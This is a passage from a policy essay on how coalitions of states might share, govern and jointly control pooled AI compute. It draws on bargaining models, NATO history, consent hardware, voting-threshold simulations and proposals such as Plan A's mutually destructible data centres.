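The leading member could offer its partners a share of the future benefits of its AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a similar deal, in which the United States and China agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. The deal looks good before the race is over, because a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. But it may fail afterwards, because the winner no longer has any incentive to share.

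The preference for a guaranteed share comes from diminishing returns. If the value of a share rises with its square root, a guaranteed 20% share is worth 0.45 and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20. A country with a 20% chance of winning would accept the promise of a 20% share even if it thought the winner only 50% likely to keep it, since half of 0.45 is more than 0.20. An unreliable promise can therefore keep a weak member in the coalition, but a member with a good chance of winning by itself would want much better assurance.

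MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help make such commitments credible, perhaps by enforcing a treaty automatically, but they admit that this is very challenging. Members also have to decide whether to trust the promise before they have an AI that both sides would trust to enforce it.

A simpler answer is for the leader to share the gains as the work goes along. If partners receive each new model and a part of each year's revenue, the leader never owes them much at once, and they find out early if it stops sharing. This doesn't cover the last and largest gain, which might arrive suddenly.

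Partners could also retain control of something the winner will still need. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. A winner that depended on Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips would have a reason to keep sharing, at least until its AI had helped it replace them.

### A member the coalition cannot afford to lose

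Refusing chips or models to a pivotal member weakens the coalition as well as the member. Under a 1951 American law, any country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc risked losing American aid, but presidents repeatedly made exceptions for allies. A member that knows the others need it can also ask for exceptions or payment.

A member's bargaining power may have little to do with how much it contributes. One measure of that power is the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds to the group over every order in which the members could have joined. Cai and colleagues used it to divide the gains in their climate model. In the earlier example, A, B and C hold 40, 15 and 10 units of compute and lose 40% of their capability to restrictions. If the gain depends only on whether they lead the outsider, their shares of it are as follows.

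| Outsider's compute | Who is needed for a lead | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 | A with either B or C | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 30 | A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 33 | All three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When the outsider has 30 units, B has as much bargaining power as A, with little more than a third of the compute. C has no bargaining power, but if the outsider adds 3 units, C has as much as A or B. A would therefore prefer to fix the shares while the outsider is far behind, while B and C would do better to wait. If all three wait, they will be bargaining when a quarrel does the most damage.

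B's threat to leave is credible only if B would be better off leaving. Suppose the lead is worth 20 to B and it loses 15 from its restrictions. B would then lose 5 by leaving, so its threat is a bluff. If it loses 25 from the restrictions, B needs a payment of at least 5 to stay, and A and C might be willing to pay far more. B therefore has good reason to exaggerate its losses, and its partners can't easily check how much capability it has lost because of a restriction.

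The coalition can reduce this leverage by holding more compute than it needs, so that it could lose any member except perhaps the largest and still lead. It can also ask each member for a deposit that the member forfeits if inspectors prove a breach. If B would gain 10 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, a deposit of more than 20 means B would lose on average by cheating. Unlike cutting off B's chips, taking its deposit doesn't weaken the coalition. A deposit could deter a breach for commercial profit, but it is unlikely to deter a government that expects to dominate the world or fears losing to the outsider.

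Paying B uses up money and also teaches other members that threats work. Paying every member by a published formula avoids rewarding the members who complain most. But if the formula follows the Shapley value, the payments will change each time the outsider buys more chips.

### When outsiders bid for members

The coalition may also have to compete with outside offers to its members. Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a project in which the European Union, Canada and Australia would spend about $500 billion over four years to build AI as capable as America's. Members of that project would face the same temptation to leave as members of the coalition, although the project would not restrict its AI for safety.

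Leicht expects the United States to approach the coalition's prospective members one at a time. For example, it might offer Britain huge investments in data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts Britain would refuse. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to be reliable members in any case, because they depend on American protection. These are forecasts, since nobody has tried to form such a coalition.

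The United States could also use threats. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter rules in cloud contracts, trade measures on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. The draft would bar members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The likely target was a Chinese-led organisation that Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica, but Brookings warns that the wording could also cover a project by middle powers. The department may never have sent the letter.

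A bidder has an advantage over a coalition that would lose its lead if any one member left. Suppose there are five members and each would leave for a payment of 10. The bidder needs to pay only one of them, so it spends 10. The coalition may have to spend 50, because it doesn't know which member the bidder will approach, and if it pays one to stay, the rest will ask for the same. If the coalition had enough spare compute to lose any one member and still lead, the bidder would have to pay at least two members to leave.

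Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form that a defector can't take back. Each would own a share of the project and lose it by leaving early. This would make a member more expensive to buy off and less useful to the buyer.

Leicht would also have the members threaten to withhold supplies that the American chip industry needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines, if Washington blocked their own chip purchases. Nvidia would then have a reason to lobby for the members. Brookings thinks that using these supplies as a weapon would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should avoid, and prefers stockpiles, more suppliers and software that can move between clouds. Leicht's threat depends heavily on a few members. If the Netherlands controls the machines, Washington would try to win it over first. Stockpiles don't depend on any one country's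 loyalty, but chips become outdated quickly.

Commitments that members can't take back are probably the better protection against both bribes and threats, but governments will be slow to make them. A government can seize a data centre on its own soil whatever it has signed, so the most secure commitment would be to place some of its chips in another member's territory. It would first want a say in how the other members use them.

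## Shared command over pooled compute

Under shared command, members jointly decide how to use the coalition's compute and AI systems, so a government that places chips abroad keeps a say in how those chips are used. Inspections, payments and penalties can only discourage a member from loosening its restrictions. Shared command could prevent a member from loosening them alone, because it couldn't run the chips without the others. How well this works depends on who controls the machines, and governments have rarely given up that much control over anything they consider vital to their security.

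### Three degrees of joint control

In *coordinated national projects*, each member runs its own chips and agrees with the others on common restrictions. A member can secretly loosen its restrictions, so its partners depend on inspectors. In a *joint project on members' soil*, one organisation with staff from several countries trains the models in data centres that the members host. Foreign staff would probably notice if the host dropped a safety review, but the host could still send in police and seize the data centre. With *consent hardware*, the chips check for electronic signatures from several members before they run a large job.

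| | Can a member loosen alone? | What can it take when it leaves? | Closest military parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated national projects | Yes, until the others notice | All its chips | National troops under a NATO commander |
| Joint project on members' soil | Only by taking over a site | The chips on its soil | NATO's jointly owned radar planes |
| Consent hardware | Only by breaking the lock | Chips it can't use for large jobs | Nuclear missiles with two keys |

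Aarne and Petrie describe two vetoes that hardware could give each bloc of states. One would disable much of another bloc's AI compute. The other, which is harder to build, would stop only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments. They don't expect states to use either veto often. The vetoes' main purpose would be to let a country that has fallen behind bargain for slower progress or a share of the technology. They think such bargains could eventually lead to a single shared project for all the most advanced work.

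### What NATO members gave up and took back

NATO has had an integrated military command since 1951, always headed by an American officer. Members keep what NATO calls "full command" of their own forces and lend the commander narrower powers for particular tasks.

France showed how easily a member can take those powers back. In March 1966 President de Gaulle announced that French forces would leave the integrated command and that foreign troops and headquarters would have to leave France. The last French forces left NATO command within months. The allies had until April 1967 to clear their bases, and they moved their military headquarters to Belgium. France remained in the alliance and rejoined the integrated command in 2009. Its departure was most expensive for the allies that had built on French soil, and anyone who puts chips in a partner's country would face a similar risk.

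In Afghanistan, governments stayed in the coalition but limited the commander's powers through national caveats, which restricted where and how their troops could fight. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in the relatively quiet north. In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman trace the differences between countries' caveats mainly to domestic politics. Multiparty governments tended to impose tighter caveats because they had to satisfy their most reluctant partner. Where a president or a single party decided, the caveats depended more on the leader's own views and could change with the leader.

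Caveats made the force less effective and exposed the allies in the more violent south to more of the danger. In a compute coalition, caveats could also protect safety restrictions. A member might allow the others to use its chips only for models that have passed an outside review, and that caveat would still apply if the others lost interest in reviews.

Joint ownership makes it harder for a member to take back what it contributed. NATO owns a fleet of radar planes with crews from many countries. Germany opposed the intervention in Libya, and in March 2011 it withdrew its crew members from flights over the Mediterranean. It could not withdraw the planes, and other members kept flying them.

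Allies have shared command most tightly over nuclear weapons. Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles from 1959 to 1963, and a launch required one key held by a British officer and another by an American. Control was looser elsewhere. In 1960 visiting members of the US Congress found an allied plane armed with an American nuclear weapon and guarded by one American soldier with a rifle. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded electronic locks for the weapons in Europe, an idea that consent hardware would apply to chips.

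The United States wanted locks on weapons that others might use, but it was much less willing to share control of its own weapons. In the early 1960s it proposed a Multilateral Force of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, which several allies would own and crew together. The allies would have helped pay for the missiles, but Washington would have kept a veto over firing them. France refused to take part, Britain was reluctant, and President Johnson stopped pushing the plan in late 1964.

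The leading member of a compute coalition would have similar reasons for not letting others outvote it. But chips are useful every day, whereas the missiles would have been useful only in a crisis, so partners might accept the leader's veto in return for regular access. The nuclear record also suggests that consent hardware will most likely appear first on chips that the leading member supplies to others, and that the leader will be slow to accept the same locks on its own.

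### Who has to agree

If every member must consent to a decision, any one of them can block it. When the chips can run anything the members haven't banned, the least worried member can block new restrictions and so sets the coalition's level of caution. Aarne and Petrie expect this problem to grow as more states get a veto. If the chips can run only what the members have approved, the most worried member sets the level instead. A coalition that wants to keep its restrictions would therefore do better with a list of permitted work, although it would be slower to adopt new methods.

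The alternative is to let a decision pass with *k* votes out of *n*. A member can then block a decision alone only if it holds at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) If a decision needs four votes out of five, for example, a member needs two votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could write rules to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, or to force the leader to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, and suggest that smaller states could share one.

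The earlier example with 40, 15 and 10 units of compute shows why votes are hard to divide. If votes are proportional to compute, A has 62% of them and wins every majority vote alone. If each member has one vote, B and C can decide how to use A's 40 units, although they supply only 25 between them. A would probably refuse to join on those terms unless it had a veto.

### Permissions that expire

Members need to update the rules on their chips as AI changes, but a member that prefers the old rules could decline to install the new ones. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have each set of rules expire, for example after three months. The chips would then lock until their owner installed a new set signed by all the approvers, the states or blocs whose signatures the chips require.

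The deadline creates a hold-up problem. Shortly before the rules expire, any approver can demand concessions in return for its signature. The threat is worst from an approver that has secretly learned to unlock its own chips, because its refusal would disable everyone's chips except its own.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to require fewer signatures for extending the existing rules than for changing them, but the right number is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, no approver can stop the others from extending the rules. But if all the approvers agree on stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in its own data centres. If an extension needs a majority, two of three approvers can threaten to refuse it unless the third meets their demands.

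Chips could report which rules they are following, but a government could claim that chips running the old rules had been lost in transit. A secure signing device might prevent an approver from signing two conflicting sets of rules. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

They also suggest that when a chip's rules expire, it should switch to a permanent, more restrictive fallback set instead of locking. It could still run small jobs, and perhaps some models that the members had already judged safe. A deadlock would then stop new research but not most everyday uses of AI, so an approver would gain less by withholding its signature. Losing a vote would also be easier for members to accept.

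Such rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of advanced research indefinitely. In a race, even a short deadlock sets the members back, because the outsider's research continues while they argue.

### A simulation with four members

A simulation of nuclear deterrence gives some idea of how many votes a coalition should require. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) models four states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to retaliate against an apparent attack. Each member votes yes with one probability if the attack is real and another, usually much lower, if it is a false alarm.

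A good voting rule produces few missed responses and few mistaken ones. Aambø compares thresholds by taking the chance that the coalition responds to a real attack and subtracting the chance that it retaliates against a false alarm. The formulas give these results for two of the cases:

| Yes votes needed | Reliable members: responds to a real attack | Reliable members: retaliates by mistake | Unreliable members: responds to a real attack | Unreliable members: retaliates by mistake |
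|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 97.4% | 59.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 47.5% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 4 | 52.2% | Less than 0.001% | 13.0% | 0.2% |

Reliable members each vote yes in 85% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, compared with 60% and 20% for unreliable members. In both cases, a threshold of two votes scores best. If one vote is enough, a single member's error starts a war, but two members seldom make the same error at once. Requiring three or four votes lets one or two doubters block a justified response. Aambø calls the two-vote rule a majority, although two votes out of four is half.

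Aambø also used 14 sets of probabilities to compare seven ways of dividing the votes. This comparison used a different score, roughly the chance that a real attack attracts more votes than a false alarm. Equal votes scored highest, at 0.93. A scheme that gave one member a veto at most thresholds scored 0.90, and one that left the decision to a single member scored 0.72. Giving some members extra votes helped only if those members were better informed, and otherwise hurt. Excluding one case in which the members were almost guessing, a coalition with equal votes and a threshold of two responded to 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms.

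These results count a missed response and a mistaken one as equally bad. Among reliable members, raising the threshold from two votes to three prevents 1.4 mistaken responses per 100 false alarms but adds 9.8 missed responses per 100 real attacks. With real attacks and false alarms equally common, the higher threshold would be better only if a mistaken response were more than seven times as bad as a missed one. A mistaken nuclear strike could easily be that bad, but a mistaken order to stop a training run for a few days would not be.

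The model also assumes that members vote honestly and independently, but a member suspected of cheating would vote against being cut off from a coalition's compute. If the suspect were guilty, at least two of three other reliable members would still vote yes 94% of the time, but all three would do so only 61% of the time, and there would never be four yes votes. A coalition that requires unanimous consent therefore can't punish any member unless it takes away the suspect's vote.

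### Where the machines stand

Whatever the voting rule, the chips are located in some country, and that country's government may be able to seize them or cut off their power. In 1975, after the US Congress had banned arms sales to Turkey, the Turkish government took control of American bases on its soil and suspended most of their work for three years. During the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, the authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik, an air base where the United States was believed to keep about 50 nuclear bombs.

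A promise of joint consent is weak if one partner has all the equipment. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed that neither would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. But the factories and bombs were in America. Congress, which had not been told of the agreement, ended most sharing of nuclear secrets in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

Placing chips abroad can make a member less able to defect. Suppose B puts 10 of its 15 units in A's territory. If B left, it would take only 5, and the coalition would still lead by 36 to 30. Even if B joined the outsider, the coalition would lead by 36 to 35. But the host could keep the chips if it left. If B put the 10 units in C's territory instead, C could leave with 20 and reduce the coalition to 27. Any country hosting 15 or more units could end the lead by leaving, so the coalition would have to spread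 its 65 units over at least five countries to prevent this.

Consent hardware solves only part of the problem. If B left with 15 locked units, it couldn't add them to the outsider's compute, so the outsider would stay at 30 instead of reaching 45. But the coalition would still lose the chips, and therefore its lead.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, would place each side's new computers where the other can destroy them. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If either side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres, without having to attack its homeland.

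The arrangement is meant to make the growth of compute reversible. Under the plan, the two countries hold back improvements in AI software but keep building computers, and their compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

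Forethought doubts that a country could detect a breach and destroy the computers in time. Even a few days' delay might let the cheating country finish, or copy its best models to a safe place. That country might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend the sites. The problem gets harder when a third power catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

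Forethought's greatest worry is that if one side broke the deal, the other would choose not to respond. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would deter them from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that destroying American data centres would lead to the loss of its own.

China might also end up weaker relative to the United States. In Forethought's account, both countries keep some older chips in storage, but the United States has far more of them, so destroying the rest would reduce China's compute from roughly half of America's to a tenth. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop the response to a false alarm.

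Forethought leans towards limiting the growth of compute at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. The two countries could add computers later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable computers they had already built.

Plan A also has no formal procedure for settling disputes before the countries reach the point of destruction. Other countries would eventually join and host data centres, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers with hardly any vote. They might object to having so little influence over machines that could make their territory a target.

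Allies would need something gentler than bombing a member's data centre. A host could cut the data centre's power while inspectors investigated, which would be easier to order and to undo.

### Designs for a multinational project

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* comes closest to describing a joint project located in member countries. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core sites, fewer than the number of members, so that enough researchers work together in one place. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and each would get access to the results, perhaps in proportion to its contribution. The project would try to avoid compute located in non-member countries or owned by foreign companies.

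They want member states to oversee the project and appointed leaders to run it with considerable freedom, which they hope will avoid the slow search for consensus that has delayed some earlier international projects. They don't propose a voting rule or say who could stop a training run. They expect a project with many owners to be less secretive than a national one, because members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology from others.

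The proposal leaves these choices to the founding members, which is reasonable for a short document. But a government would find it hard to decide whether to join without knowing whether the other members could outvote it on safety. Leaders with more freedom can act faster, but they can also loosen a restriction before members can object.

A shorter version, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, describes work by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on training methods that let several national computing centres contribute to one model. Each centre keeps control of its own machines and data. Governments will find this easier to accept than a single shared site, but it also lets any member disconnect its machines and continue alone. A member that has a copy of the model can build on everything the group has achieved so far.

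A joint project would also reduce the number of places where an accident could start. In the earlier example, replacing the five members' projects with one equally careful project would cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 9.6% to 2%. That benefit disappears if the members also run advanced projects of their own.

### What members risk by deciding together

Joint decisions take time. If the outsider suddenly pulled ahead, or a model began to behave dangerously, ministers in several countries would have to understand what had happened before they could vote. The members could let a duty officer halt the work immediately and require a vote only to restart it.

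One shared project also gives thieves a single, more valuable target. The members can guard one site better than five, and thieves can no longer choose the member with the weakest security. But more people from more countries would have access, and each member would depend on the others' background checks. The Americans relied on Britain's assurances about Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team and gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the atomic bomb.

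A body that controls most of the world's advanced chips could abuse that power against its own members or their citizens. Aarne and Petrie would limit the body to dealing with threats to international security and would not allow locks on personal devices. They would also guarantee everyone a basic amount of computing that no later vote could take away.

Shared command stops a member from loosening safety restrictions alone, but frightened members could still vote to loosen them together. They would at least consider the combined effect, so they might avoid the earlier cascade, in which three members loosened restrictions one after another and all ended up slightly worse off.

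Members that disagree about the danger would vote differently. Suppose the outsider has caught up, and A and B think loosening adds a 10% risk of catastrophe while C thinks it adds 30%. Using the earlier model's odds, C would estimate that loosening lowers the group's chance of a good outcome from 0.60 to 0.56. Under simple majority rule, A and B would outvote C, and if the chips had consent hardware, C couldn't leave with usable ones. Before it hands over its chips, C should therefore insist on a veto over loosening.

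The coalition could require everyone's consent to loosen a restriction but let any single member order a short pause. If each of four members had a 5% chance a year of ordering a needless pause, the chance of at least one each year would be 18.5%, which is tolerable if a pause lasts a few days. The others would find C's veto over loosening restrictions harder to tolerate. If A and B became convinced that the veto would make them lose to the outsider, they might seize the chips on their soil and try to break the locks.
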